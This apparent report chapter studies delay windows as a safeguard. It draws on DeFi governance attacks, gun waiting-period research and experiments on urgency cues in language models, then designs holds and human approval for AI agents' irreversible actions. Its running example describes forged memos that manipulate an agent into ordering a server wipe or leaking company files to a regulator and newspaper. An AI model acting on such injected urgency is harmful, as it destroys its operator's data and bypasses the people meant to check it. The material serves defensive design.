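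Beanstalk also had people who could cancel. After the theft, the founders used their ownership rights to pause the protocol and switch off voting. They could presumably have done the same the day before, so they had enough time to cancel, but they never started the check that would have led them to do so.

The attack on Beanstalk depended on its emergency procedure. Under the standard procedure, voting closed before a proposal took effect, so votes that appeared in the same transaction would not have counted. The emergency procedure checked only for votes, which the attacker could borrow, so he did not have to invent an emergency.

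### The Compound error

Compound, a lending protocol, had no emergency procedure that could have helped when its Proposal 62 went wrong. The proposal changed how Compound rewards its users with COMP, its voting token. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September 2021 after the normal delays, during which nobody spotted an error in the code. The error let some users claim far more COMP than they were due.

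The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the scale of the problem that night. Users' deposits were safe, but NewsBTC quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as writing that there were "no admin controls or community tools to disable the COMP distribution". Any change had to go through a seven-day process, which delayed the repair. Blockworks explains that Compound had introduced the process partly to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

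Within hours, a member submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off the rewards until someone found a proper fix. It won the vote, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' products that collect COMP automatically. Proposal 64 corrected the error without this side effect. Voters approved it unanimously, then had to wait for the time lock while, according to CoinMarketCap, up to $43 million was still at risk. The fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update.

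Compound (2021) published the totals a week later:

| What happened to the tokens | COMP |
|---|---|
| Users claimed them wrongly and returned them | 163,000 |
| Users could have claimed them but did not | 130,000 |
| Still missing | about 200,000 |

If CoinMarketCap's $43 million refers to the 130,000 unclaimed tokens, each was worth about $330 and the missing ones about $66 million. At that price, the returned, unclaimed and missing tokens together were worth about $163 million. That nearly matches the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token*, which therefore seems to include tokens that users returned or never took. The number of tokens affected also grew during the wait, from the roughly 280,000 listed as at risk in Proposal 63 to a final total of 493,000.

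The delay also helped by giving people time to discover that the hasty repair would cause its own damage. But the protocol was losing tens of millions of dollars, and a few days of broken products might have done less harm than waiting.

Compound could only ask for the money back, and users returned a little under half of what they had wrongly claimed. Afterwards, a member of its forum suggested letting the community roll back a faulty update. This would be a narrow emergency exception, because it could only restore code that voters had approved before. It would not have recovered any tokens, though, and an attacker might use it to bring back an error that a later update had fixed.

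### Pausing and other emergency powers

Compound shows how a delay without an emergency exception can do harm, and Beanstalk shows the danger of an exception that allows any action. A protocol can largely avoid both problems by letting a small group pause it immediately while all other changes wait. The same reasoning applies to disabling an encryption key before destroying it.

| | Exception that allows only pausing | Exception that allows any action |
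|---|---|---|
| Error like Compound's | The payouts stop, and the repair waits | The payouts stop, and the repair takes effect immediately |
| Attack like Beanstalk's | The attacker can freeze the protocol | The attacker can take the money |
| Reversing a mistaken order | Lift the pause | Often impossible |

With the power to pause rewards alone, Compound could have stopped the payouts on the first night and spent nine days on the repair with little harm. If Beanstalk's emergency procedure had allowed only a pause, the attacker could have used a billion-dollar loan to halt the protocol but not to take its funds.

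For *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents and verified the details of 52 in which someone used emergency powers to intervene. Small groups holding the necessary keys typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes, while appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes. Interventions that needed a vote took days or weeks. The narrowest measures, such as freezing one account or one function, worked about as well as stopping a whole protocol and were slightly faster.

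Councils contained the damage 54% of the time and key holders 38%, but only nine of the cases involved a council. Interventions by vote had the highest success rate, at 88%, but there were only five, and most recovered money after someone else had contained the attack. Their success rate is therefore not evidence that a pause should be put to a vote.

Even 30 minutes is too slow for a theft like Beanstalk's, which was over in one transaction. Pausing works when losses continue for hours or the attacker has further targets. In November 2025, an attacker exploited one weakness in several of the pools that hold users' money at Balancer, an exchange protocol. The team could not stop the theft from the older pools because its power to pause them had expired. The designers had intended this, so that users could be sure nobody would interfere with their money. The team could still pause newer pools,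 and did so to contain the loss.

A pause triggered by a false emergency can still do harm. An attacker could provoke a pause that freezes withdrawals while his own malicious change waits in the queue, leaving users unable to withdraw before the change takes effect. A borrower who can't repay a loan during a pause may also lose his collateral when the pause ends. Protocols can avoid some of this harm by limiting what the emergency group can freeze. The group at Curve, an exchange, can stop the issue of new tokens but cannot block deposits or withdrawals. A lending protocol can suspend the seizure of collateral while accepting repayments.

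Larger emergency powers are harder to keep safe, even when their purpose is protective. MakerDAO, now called Sky, had a module that could shut down its whole currency system and return the collateral to users, but it has since abandoned the module. Elem and Talmon attribute such difficulties to the risk of a malicious shutdown and the enormous effort of unwinding everything.

### Drift and the attacks of summer 2026

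Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft to North Korean actors who deceived people at Drift rather than breaking its code. According to BlockSec, any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could change the exchange's administrators, markets and withdrawal limits with no time lock. In effect, the council had a permanent emergency exception that allowed any action.

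Drift said in a statement quoted by Garcia (2026) that the attacker had used "durable nonces" to take over the council's powers. Durable nonces let someone sign a Solana transaction in advance and submit it later, so the attacker may have held the approvals for days. According to QuillAudits, the preparations took place between 23 and 30 March, and Drift moved to the council without a time lock on 27 March. A time lock would have given the other three members a chance to see that control was about to pass to a stranger, though it would not have helped if they had been deceived as well.

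Several smaller thefts followed. In June, an attacker took about $1.58 million from Token of Power, which had no time lock. Bitcoinist reports that the attacker proposed, approved and executed the change in a single block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain adds at one time. In July, another attacker spent about $4 million on votes at Bonk DAO and took $20.5 million from its treasury. Proposals there took effect as soon as they passed, according to the security company Blockaid. It counted at least seven such takeovers between 9 June and 6 August.

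Months before the Bonk theft, someone tried a nearly identical proposal on another protocol, Reserve. Voters noticed and rejected it within 24 hours, according to Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026). Hypernative sells monitoring software, and Reserve's defence involved one of its customers, so it has an interest in telling this story. OpenZeppelin, which also sells security services, credits its monitoring with stopping a $24 million attack on Compound in 2024. Both accounts are plausible, but they describe successes that the companies chose to publicise.

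An attack on Moonwell, a lending protocol, in March 2026 shows why voting down a proposal is not always a safe defence. The attacker spent about $1,800 on votes and threatened $1 million, according to The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack*. At one point 68% of the votes opposed him, but Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell faces $1 million governance attack* describes fears that he was holding more votes back for the last minute. Moonwell also had a safeguard that an attacker could not outvote, an emergency group called the "Break Glass Guardian" that could take away his control before the proposal took effect.

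### A seven-day time lock that failed

Term Finance, a lending protocol, had a time lock and still lost about $8.5 million in August 2026. Its depositors had seven days to veto any change, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026). QuillAudits reports that the attacker gave his proposal the same title and wording that Term's managers used for routine updates. The proposal contained 17 instructions to cut the delay to zero, give him control of it and move the depositors' money to a destination he had set up, and it was ready to execute six days later.

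Sentora notes that early accounts disagreed about the cause. Some said custom code bypassed the veto, while others said the delay ran out without anyone using the veto. BlockSec's *~$10.26M Lost* (2026) supports the second explanation and adds that depositors had to convert their shares into voting tokens before they could veto anything, which almost none had done. There were so few other votes that the attacker could buy a majority. A depositor who had read all 17 instructions on the first day would still have had to persuade others to convert their shares in time, or withdraw his own money.

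The default also worked against the depositors, because the proposal would pass when the delay expired unless someone objected. The attacker therefore didn't need anyone at Term to believe the story. defiprime's *Term Finance*, written hours after the theft, could not yet explain why an ordinary account had been able to queue such a change.

The proposal could change the time lock's own settings, so once it took effect, the attacker no longer had to wait. A protocol can limit this danger by requiring a separate, longer delay for any change that shortens the time lock, and by not allowing such a change to be combined with other instructions. Shortening the delay would then change nothing else, and everyone who saw it would know that another change was probably coming.

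## Whether waiting changes the decision, in people and in language models

A time lock protects a protocol only if someone reads the pending change and objects to it. In principle, a delay could also work without anyone else objecting, if whoever gave the order changes their mind before the window ends. American laws that make handgun buyers wait provide evidence that people do this.

### Waiting periods for handguns

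Handgun waiting period laws make a buyer wait, typically two to seven days, before taking the gun home. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) estimated how these laws affect gun deaths. They traced every change in the state laws from 1970 to 2014. Counting Washington, D.C., 44 states had a waiting period at some point in those years.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in deaths in states that adopt a waiting period with the change elsewhere over the same years. Suppose gun homicides fall by 20% in the first group and by 5% in the second. The method puts the 5% down to whatever was happening everywhere and credits the law with the rest. As an equation:

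ln *r* = *state* + *year* + *βW* + *γB* + *controls* + *error*

Here *r* is the number of deaths per 100,000 adults, *W* is 1 where a waiting period is in force and 0 elsewhere, and *B* is 1 where background checks on buyers are in force and 0 elsewhere. The controls include income, poverty, alcohol consumption and age. For gun homicides, *β* was −0.186. Since *e* to the power of −0.186 is 0.83, the rate was about 17% lower with a waiting period.

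A state that chooses to make buyers wait may be fighting violence in other ways too, which would make the law look more effective than it is. Luca and colleagues therefore also looked at the Brady Act, a federal law that required a background check and a five-day wait for handguns from licensed dealers between February 1994 and November 1998. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because of this law. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%.

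| Type of death | 1977–2014 | 1977–2014, allowing for each state's own trend | 1990–1998, around the Brady Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicide | 17% lower | 12% lower | 17% lower |
| Other homicide | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Gun suicide | 7% lower | No clear change | 6% lower |
| Other suicide | No clear change | 5% higher (borderline) | No clear change |

The homicide result is fairly robust, and there is no sign that people who had to wait for a gun killed by other means instead. The suicide result is weaker. If gun suicides were already falling in the states that adopted waiting periods, the simple comparison overstates the law's effect. Once Luca and colleagues account for such trends, the effect on gun suicides disappears, and suicides by other means may even rise.

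Later studies of suicide are more favourable to waiting periods. Arnold and Priestley (2025) found that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without such a law, presumably because fewer people there could avoid the wait by driving across the border. RAND, a research organisation, found "moderate" evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicide and total homicide. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reported this rating from one edition of RAND's gun policy review.

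The researchers counted deaths, so they couldn't observe whether any buyer decided against a killing. Luca and colleagues suggest that anger and suicidal impulses pass, and cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local American football team unexpectedly loses. They also suggest that a delay may remove the opportunity for violence, or deter buyers who wanted the gun only for that night. Under the Brady Act, police also used the five days to check the buyer's background. The checks probably don't explain the result, since some states had instant checks and no wait, and checks alone had no clear effect on gun homicides.

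A few days' delay can apparently prevent some impulsive and irreversible acts. Staged urgency is a harder case because a fraudster can keep contacting the victim during the delay to renew the fear, whereas no one is working to keep an angry gun buyer angry. The victim's fear also rests on a false belief that waiting alone does not correct, which may be why some scam victims persist after a bank has held their payment.

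### Four seconds or fifteen

Even a very short pause can change how people judge. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) builds on a 2023 experiment in which people decided whether someone had broken a rule. Such experiments use cases where a rule's wording and purpose conflict. If a rule bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but not the purpose, and a visitor with filthy bare feet does the reverse. Some participants had to answer within four seconds, while others had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

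People who waited interpreted the rule more literally. Breaking the rule's wording increased the share of people who said it had been broken by about 66 percentage points in the group that waited and 48 in the hurried group. Breaking its purpose increased that share by 24 points in the group that waited and 39 in the hurried group. Nunes and colleagues think the pause lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. However, the people who waited also had to justify their answers in a short paragraph, so the writing may explain part of the difference.

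Reading a rule literally could help against staged urgency, though the literal reading isn't always right. In the Friday example, a hurried employee might feel that wiping the server respects the spirit of a rule against deleting company data, because the rule is meant to protect the company and its staff. After a pause, he might be more likely to notice that he would still be deleting company data.

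Nunes and colleagues put the same kind of question to language models. They could not make a model wait, so they told it either that it would have 4 seconds to answer or that it must reflect for 15 seconds. The model replied with a single number and did the same amount of processing in both cases, so any difference between the answers came from the words about time.

Among the older models, these words had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, but they did affect Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. When someone had broken only the wording of a rule, Gemini called this a violation 54% of the time under the four-second instruction and 70% under the other. Claude's rate rose from 89% to 98%. In a later test, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash became more literal when told to reflect, as people do, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave more weight to the rule's purpose.

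Some of these effects vanished when the researchers reworded the general instructions or swapped the numbers that stood for yes and no. Mentioning time pressure can evidently shift a model's judgement, but it's hard to predict which models will shift, or in which direction. The questions were also about shoes and dogs, with no emergency and nothing for the model to do except answer.

### An urgency cue in a negotiation

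In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate as a hiring manager and a job candidate. The copies had four, five or six minutes to agree on salary, holidays and other terms, and if the time ran out, there was no deal. Each message used up as much time as a person would take to say it.

When Sehgal and colleagues stated the time limit only at the start, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. With a countdown before every message, they reached a deal in 97. In a separate comparison, the researchers replaced the countdown by telling the model that the deadline was approaching and to "act with urgency", which produced more deals than the countdown did.

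The sentence was the same on the first turn as on the last, so it gave no information about how much time was left. The model responded more strongly to this vague demand to hurry than to the number of seconds remaining. This should worry anyone who expects an agent to discount urgency that comes without evidence, since an attacker can easily put the same sentence in an email.

But the deadline in the game was real, and an agent that hurried was usually doing the right thing. With the countdown, at least, the agents did not accept noticeably worse terms on average. The experiment shows that a model is sensitive to urgency, but not that false urgency would fool it. Sehgal and colleagues tested the urgency sentence on only one model, so others may react differently. The simulated frauds of He and colleagues used false emergencies, but they don't isolate the effect of urgency.

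The countdown clearly raised the number of deals in five of the ten combinations of model and reasoning setting. GPT-4.1's deal rate rose from 45% to 72%, while Qwen3-8B's stayed at about 31% with reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal under any condition, so its results are weak evidence about the countdown's effect.

The negotiations also showed that these models keep track of time poorly. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 98 to 100% of cases when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so it could evidently negotiate under a limit. But the agents had no clock, and they behaved as though they had plenty of time left unless someone told them how much had passed. Sehgal and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents failed to notice that their stored information was out of date.

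A language model agent does not experience the wait during a delay window. If the system holds an order on Friday evening and asks the agent about it again on Saturday, the agent can detect that it is Saturday only if its input includes that information.

### Why rereading is not cooling off

A person who sleeps on a decision comes back to it calmer, has thought about other things, and may remember that the finance director is on holiday and so is unlikely to be moving money. A language model that receives the same conversation a day later starts from the same text and has done no thinking in between.

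If reading the forged memos puts a model into some state that resembles alarm, rereading them after the delay will presumably do so again, and the effect is not known to fade in the meantime. This holds whether or not models have anything like emotions.

Let *p* be the probability that the agent orders the server wiped after reading a particular set of files. If the files and instructions are the same on Saturday, and the provider hasn't replaced the model, *p* is the same too. The agent may still give a different answer, because a model's output is usually partly random. A company could therefore ask twice, each time from the original files, and wipe the server only if the agent orders it both times, which lowers the probability of a wipe to *p*². This reduces the probability from 50% to 25% for a wavering agent, but only from 98% to 96% for one that the forgery has thoroughly convinced.

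The company could get the same improvement by asking again one second later, so the wait contributes nothing to it. By the same arithmetic, asking twice also makes the agent less likely to act when the emergency is real.

Giving the agent the date helps a little. The memos predicted a theft within the hour, and the agent can now see that the hour has passed. But the date doesn't show whether the theft took place. The agent might conclude that the money is gone and that it must now urgently send the evidence to a regulator and a newspaper before someone destroys it. In that case, the delay protects the server but doesn't stop the agent from sending out the files.

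Checking the bank balance would settle the matter, but an agent that only rereads the conversation will not see the balance. It also will not hear from a colleague who can be reached on Monday but not on Friday night.

A wait can also let a different judge decide whether to cancel the action. A second model that reads the same forged files has its own *p*, which may be lower or higher. A person who has not seen the files and can call the finance director is a better choice. This person may also be upset when the alert arrives but, unlike the agent, may calm down overnight, so the handgun study is more relevant to this person than to the agent.

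### More thinking without new facts

A delay window could give a model an occasion to reason for longer. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a longer chain might expose a weakness in the forged story. This extra reasoning takes seconds or minutes, so it would not require a day's wait.

The experiments so far give little reason to expect extra reasoning to affect a model's judgement the way a pause affects a person's. Nunes and colleagues repeated their rule questions with five reasoning models available by July 2026, at low, medium or high effort. They detected no change in the judgements of GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the wording of the rule as effort increased, whereas people give it more weight after waiting. In a small follow-up, Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning in only 3 of 24 answers at high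 effort, so the setting doesn't guarantee that a model reasons at length about a question that looks easy.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) describes a more direct test, adapted from the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet immediately or wait and get two. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to write either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow" for each of 20 simulated minutes. Eating earned one point and ended the game, and waiting until the end earned two.

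The agents had a tool for asking themselves questions, which some had to use before each decision and others could use if they chose. The odds that an agent would eat in any given minute were 42% higher when the questions were compulsory, although Manakina and colleagues had expected forced reflection to make the agents more patient. About 74% of the agents that had to use the tool reached the end without eating, compared with 78% of those for which it was optional. Manakina and colleagues suggest that the compulsory questions draw attention to the temptation just when the agent has to decide.

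The same team ran the task on eight models in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) and found a smaller effect. Forced self-questioning raised the odds of eating by only 10%. The eight models included Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the new data seem to include the earlier Gemini runs, because both papers report exactly 15 invalid runs. If so, the average effect in the other seven models was smaller still, and some of them may have shown none. Forced self-questioning probably does not make models in general much less patient, but neither study shows any sign that it makes them more patient, as a cooling-off effect would.

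Compulsory questions did change the reasons that agents gave for eating. More of them weighed costs and benefits, and fewer cited craving. Among the agents that ate, those that used more words such as "because" and "however" in their explanations were also more likely to contradict themselves. The contradiction rate was 1.9% in the quarter that used such words most densely and 0.4% in the quarter that used them least. The correlation is very weak, and contradictions were rare throughout. Still, a canceller who reads an agent's explanation should not take elaborate reasoning as a sign that the order is sound.

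The agents' language also shifted in a way that resembles cooling off. Agents that ate in the first few minutes wrote mostly about wanting the sweet, while those that gave in near the end wrote more about trade-offs and fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think this most likely happened because models have learned how people write about self-control. If a model wrote "having calmed down, I still believe the server must be wiped", that would be weak evidence that anything in the model had calmed down.

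The marshmallow test differs from a forged memo because the agents knew the rules and nobody was deceiving them, so there was no lie for them to uncover by questioning themselves. Much of their impatience also came from the roles the researchers had assigned, such as a child who craves sweets. Without an assigned age or craving, nearly all of the Gemini agents waited to the end. Self-questioning might help more when a story contains an inconsistency that a careful reader could find.

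Sehgal and colleagues also got mixed results when they told negotiating agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before every move. GPT-5.1-chat-latest went from closing almost no deals to closing 36%, more than it closed with the countdown. GPT-4.1 improved by less, and GPT-5 mini got slightly worse. In a version without the delay for speech, GPT-5 mini closed between 21% and 60% of its deals with the instruction and at least 95% without it. A designer who adds a compulsory reflection step to a delay window therefore has to test it on the specific model being used.

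The marshmallow agents could consult only themselves, while the agents in Xiao's experiment did better once they checked the fake compliance notice against authoritative records. This fits the argument that reconsidering a decision helps when the agent draws on facts from outside the conversation.

### Testing a real delay

The researchers in these four sets of experiments never held back an agent's order during a staged emergency and asked about it again later. Nunes and colleagues and the two marshmallow studies only described the passing of time in words. Elapsed time mattered in the negotiations of Sehgal and colleagues, but the deadline was genuine and the agents had no pending order to reconsider. The claim that waiting alone does little for a model therefore rests mainly on how models work, with indirect support from experiments.

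A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give an agent the forged files from the Friday example, record whether it orders the server wiped, and then ask it to decide again under different conditions.

| Second decision | What could change the answer |
|---|---|
| Same agent and files, one second later | Chance |
| Same agent and files, one day later | Chance, plus any effect of the wait itself |
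| Same agent and files, with the new date | Knowing that the deadline has passed |
| Same agent and files, with the date and the bank balance | Evidence that the prediction was false |
| A different model or a person, with the original files | A different judge |

If the argument about rereading is right, the first two rows should give the same results, apart from chance. The third is harder to predict, since the agent may assume the theft has happened. The fourth should make the largest difference for an agent that takes the balance seriously. The study by He and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because the model that checked most often still fell for many of the frauds.

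The researchers would also need matching cases in which the emergency is real and the pension fund is losing money. Otherwise an agent that abandons every order after a day would get a perfect score.

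## Delay windows applied to the actions of AI agents

An agent that rereads the same forged files will probably reach the same decision, so a delay window for agents has to bring in a person or a record from outside the conversation. Many of the protections developers have built for agents instead undo actions afterwards.

### Undo and its limits

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people can judge the result of an agent's action more easily than the code or command that produces it. The software, also called GoEX, therefore carries out the action first and lets the user reverse it. To reverse a request to an outside service, GoEX looks for a matching reverse request in a table, and if there is none, the language model writes one. The model may get this wrong, but GoEX records whether each reversal worked, so it should not repeat the mistake. For databases, GoEX can also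 hold a provisional change until the user confirms it, rather than undoing a completed one.

GoEX could not take back an email. For such actions, Patil and colleagues limited the damage by giving the agent access only to services that the user's request mentioned. In the Friday example, nobody had asked the agent to do anything with the server, so the agent would not have received the password needed to wipe it, whatever the memos claimed. It would still have had access to the email account, because answering email was its job.

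Later systems prepare to reverse an action before taking it. In *CoAgent* (2026), every tool that changes something first saves what it would need to reverse the change, because nothing can reconstruct a deleted database afterwards. *Parallax* (2026) describes taking a similar snapshot before any destructive action. According to Techzine's *Rubrik introduces AI agent and security layer for Claude Code*, Rubrik now keeps unalterable snapshots of customers' code outside the agent's working environment, so an agent that deletes the code can't delete the copies.

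*POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system of agents that groups its actions into small batches and can reverse a batch that makes matters worse. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen writes that STRATUS also rejects any action that would permanently destroy something. A ban is safer than a delay, but a company that sometimes has to wipe old servers can't ban such actions everywhere.

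Restoring a snapshot to undo an agent's action can also erase later work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) simulated an agent editing a file and someone else editing it afterward. Restoring the original file erased both edits. A method that merges the versions kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph, but could not resolve overlapping edits.

If staff restore the server but don't reset the agent's conversation, the forged memos stay in its context and it may order another wipe. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the environment and the agent's context to an earlier checkpoint, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. It is meant to help agents recover during long tasks, but the memory could also warn an agent before it opens the forged memos again.

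Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep information over time, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to undo outside effects such as payments were rarer still. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents on agents. Only six made clear when someone could stop an action, and only two explained how to recover from one. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, so a typical document would probably reveal even less, although companies may have safeguards they don't publish.

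Payments and emails to outsiders remain hard cases. *CoAgent* marks both as unrecoverable and holds them until the agents with priority have finished. The hold stops agents from interfering with each other, but it doesn't give a person the chance to object.

### A window for the Friday example

Suppose the company redesigns its systems before the forged memos arrive. The agent can still request any action, but only a separate program, the hold service, has the passwords for wiping servers, sending files outside the company and making payments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent cannot tamper with them.

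| The agent's request | What happens immediately | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Email a colleague | The message goes out | No answer needed |
| Disconnect the server from the network | The server goes offline with its data intact | It stays offline |
| Delete old files | The files disappear from view | The system erases them after the window |
| Wipe the server | The order waits | The order lapses |
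| Send files outside the company | The order waits | The order lapses |
| Pay a new recipient | The order waits | The order lapses |

The company decides in advance which actions must wait. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns against leaving this decision to a language model that has read the same untrusted content as the agent, because that content could lead the model to rate a dangerous request as harmless. If a fixed rule delays every wipe, a forged request cannot avoid the delay by appearing harmless.

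Waghmare and Sufi offer a starting point for the rules with a registry that sorts 536 tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They count an action as fully reversible only if the system has recorded the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The software puts any tool it does not recognise in the most restrictive class.

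The registry's labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, and his ratings matched only 75. In 67 of the other 73 cases, he rated the tool as harder to reverse than the registry did. A company would have to check the labels for its own tools. It would also have to consider the stakes, since a five-dollar payment may be irreversible but hardly needs a delay. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, lists stakes alongside reversibility as a reason for stricter controls.

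As soon as the agent orders the wipe, the hold service alerts two people the company chose beforehand from different departments, here the IT manager and the compliance officer. If the agent could choose, the memo accusing the compliance officer would be enough to make it exclude her.

The alert goes to their phones, so an attacker who controls the agent's mailbox can't delete it. Auth0, which provides login systems, sells a similar arrangement, in which the user uses a trusted device other than the one where he started the agent to approve its action.

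Either the compliance officer or the IT manager can cancel the order, but both must approve it before the hold service carries it out. If the theft is real and the compliance officer is part of it, she can block the agent's email to the regulator, but the IT manager can still read the alert and call the regulator himself.

Before anyone can approve the held action, the hold service uses its own login to retrieve the list of scheduled transfers from the bank. The IT manager also calls the finance director on the number in the staff directory, not one in the memos. If no transfer is scheduled and the fund is intact, they cancel it.

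*Faramesh* (2026) and *Right to History* (2026), two designs for controlling agents, include another kind of check at this stage. After a person approves a request, the software evaluates it again before releasing the action. In *Right to History*, this includes checking the agent's permissions, which someone may have withdrawn during the hold. Such a check can establish whether the agent is allowed to wipe the server, but only the bank's record can show whether anyone is robbing the pension fund.

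### If nobody answers

Existing products differ in what they do when a reviewer doesn't respond in time. Zapier, a service for automating office tasks, lets whoever builds the workflow set a time limit in minutes, hours, days or weeks and choose whether the workflow then continues or stops. A separate setting lets the workflow continue even if the reviewer refuses, so a careless builder could create an approval step that never blocks an action.

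AWS recommends alerting more reviewers or falling back on a safe default, which normally means blocking the action. One wallet for AI agents can hold a medium-sized payment for 15 minutes and then send it unless the owner cancels, but a large payment waits until the owner approves it.

| | Execution by default | Lapse by default |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees a false order | The attacker succeeds | Nothing happens |
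| Nobody sees a genuine order | The work is late | The work doesn't get done |
| What the attacker has to do | Avoid or deceive the cancellers | Deceive whoever approves |

If an order lapses unless a person approves it, the delay window amounts to an approval requirement. The window must still be long enough for people to notice and check the order. If it is too short, genuine orders are blocked, whereas a rule that executes orders by default lets false ones through.

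The company could also use lapse by default without requiring approval. The hold service could automatically release an order if an independent record confirmed the grounds for it, and otherwise let it lapse. For example, it could release a request to pay an invoice if the invoice matched a purchase order in the purchasing system.

The clock could instead start only when a canceller opens the alert, with the order going ahead if she doesn't object within, say, six hours. An order that nobody has seen would never take effect, and the notice time would drop out of the timing condition, leaving only *R* < *W*. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025) lists waiting for another agent's acknowledgement as one way to delay an agent's action, alongside a fixed delay and a calculated one. But a canceller may open the alert on a phone at dinner and forget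 about it.

A short deadline causes trouble under either default. According to Auth0's instructions, its consent requests expire after at most 300 seconds, which is not enough time to call a finance director on a Friday evening. The approver has to either refuse what may be a genuine order or approve it unchecked, so the deadline puts much the same pressure on her as the forged memos put on the agent.

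The agent can also resubmit a lapsed order, and a tired approver may eventually give in. In *Right to History*, the agent loses a fifth of the resources reserved for an action if a person rejects it or the time runs out, so repeated attempts drain its resources. The hold service could also show the approver every earlier refusal.

### How long the window has to be

With execution by default, the chance of stopping a false order depends on how quickly people notice it. Suppose notice times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of eight hours, so that the chance of someone noticing the order in the next hour is the same however long it has been pending. Suppose also that the canceller always needs four hours to check the story. Both figures are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. To cancel within a 24-hour window, someone has to notice the order in the first 20 hours, and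 the probability of that is:

*P*(*N* < 24 − 4) = 1 − *e*^(−20/8) = 1 − *e*^(−2.5) ≈ 0.92

A 30-second window stops nothing, because the check alone takes four hours.

The attacker in the Friday example chooses his timing deliberately. Suppose he places the order at 6 p.m. on Friday, nobody looks at alerts until 9 a.m. on Monday, and notice times measured from then follow the same distribution. His timing adds 63 hours to the notice time.

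| Length of window | Order placed while staff are watching | Order placed on Friday at 6 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 8 hours | 39% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 92% | 0% |
| 48 hours | 99.6% | 0% |
| 72 hours | Almost 100% | 46% |
| 96 hours | Almost 100% | 97% |

A window as long as Railway's 48-hour soft delete is more than enough midweek, but it is useless over a weekend when nobody is watching. The window has to last 87 hours to restore the 92%.

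These figures are only the chances that someone finishes checking in time. For a 24-hour window during the week, that chance is 92%, but if the canceller recognises a forgery three times out of four, the window stops about 69% of false orders.

### When waiting is worth the cost

Delaying an order also does harm if the emergency is real. A delay pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

where *p* is the share of urgent claims that are false, *c* the chance of catching a false one, *L* the loss this prevents and *H* the harm of waiting in a real emergency.

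Suppose, again with invented figures, that one urgent claim in five is false, the company catches 70% of the false ones, a wiped server would cost it $500,000, and waiting in a real emergency costs $50,000. Per urgent claim, the delay prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.7 × $500,000 = $70,000 and costs an average of 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000, for a net saving of $30,000.

If only one claim in twenty is false, the result reverses. The delay then prevents $17,500 of loss and causes $47,500 of harm. The two sides are equal when

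*p* = *H* / (*cL* + *H*) = 50,000 / (350,000 + 50,000) = 12.5%

or one false claim in eight. The result also reverses if waiting in a real emergency costs more than $87,500, with the other figures as in the first example. And if the attacker orders the wipe on a Friday evening and the window is 24 hours with execution by default, *c* is zero and the delay only does harm.

A company will rarely know *p*, and the delay may change it. Attackers who learn that staged urgency no longer works may stop trying, which would lower the share of false claims. A manager who applies the test to last year's claims could then conclude that the delay causes more losses than it prevents and remove it, which would give attackers a reason to try again.

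The test doesn't measure the disruption from delaying orders when nobody claims an emergency. A flat delay holds up these orders too, while a delay triggered by suspicion doesn't affect most of them. The disruption is probably small for server wipes, because companies can usually plan them days ahead, but it can be much larger for email.

### Immediate containment

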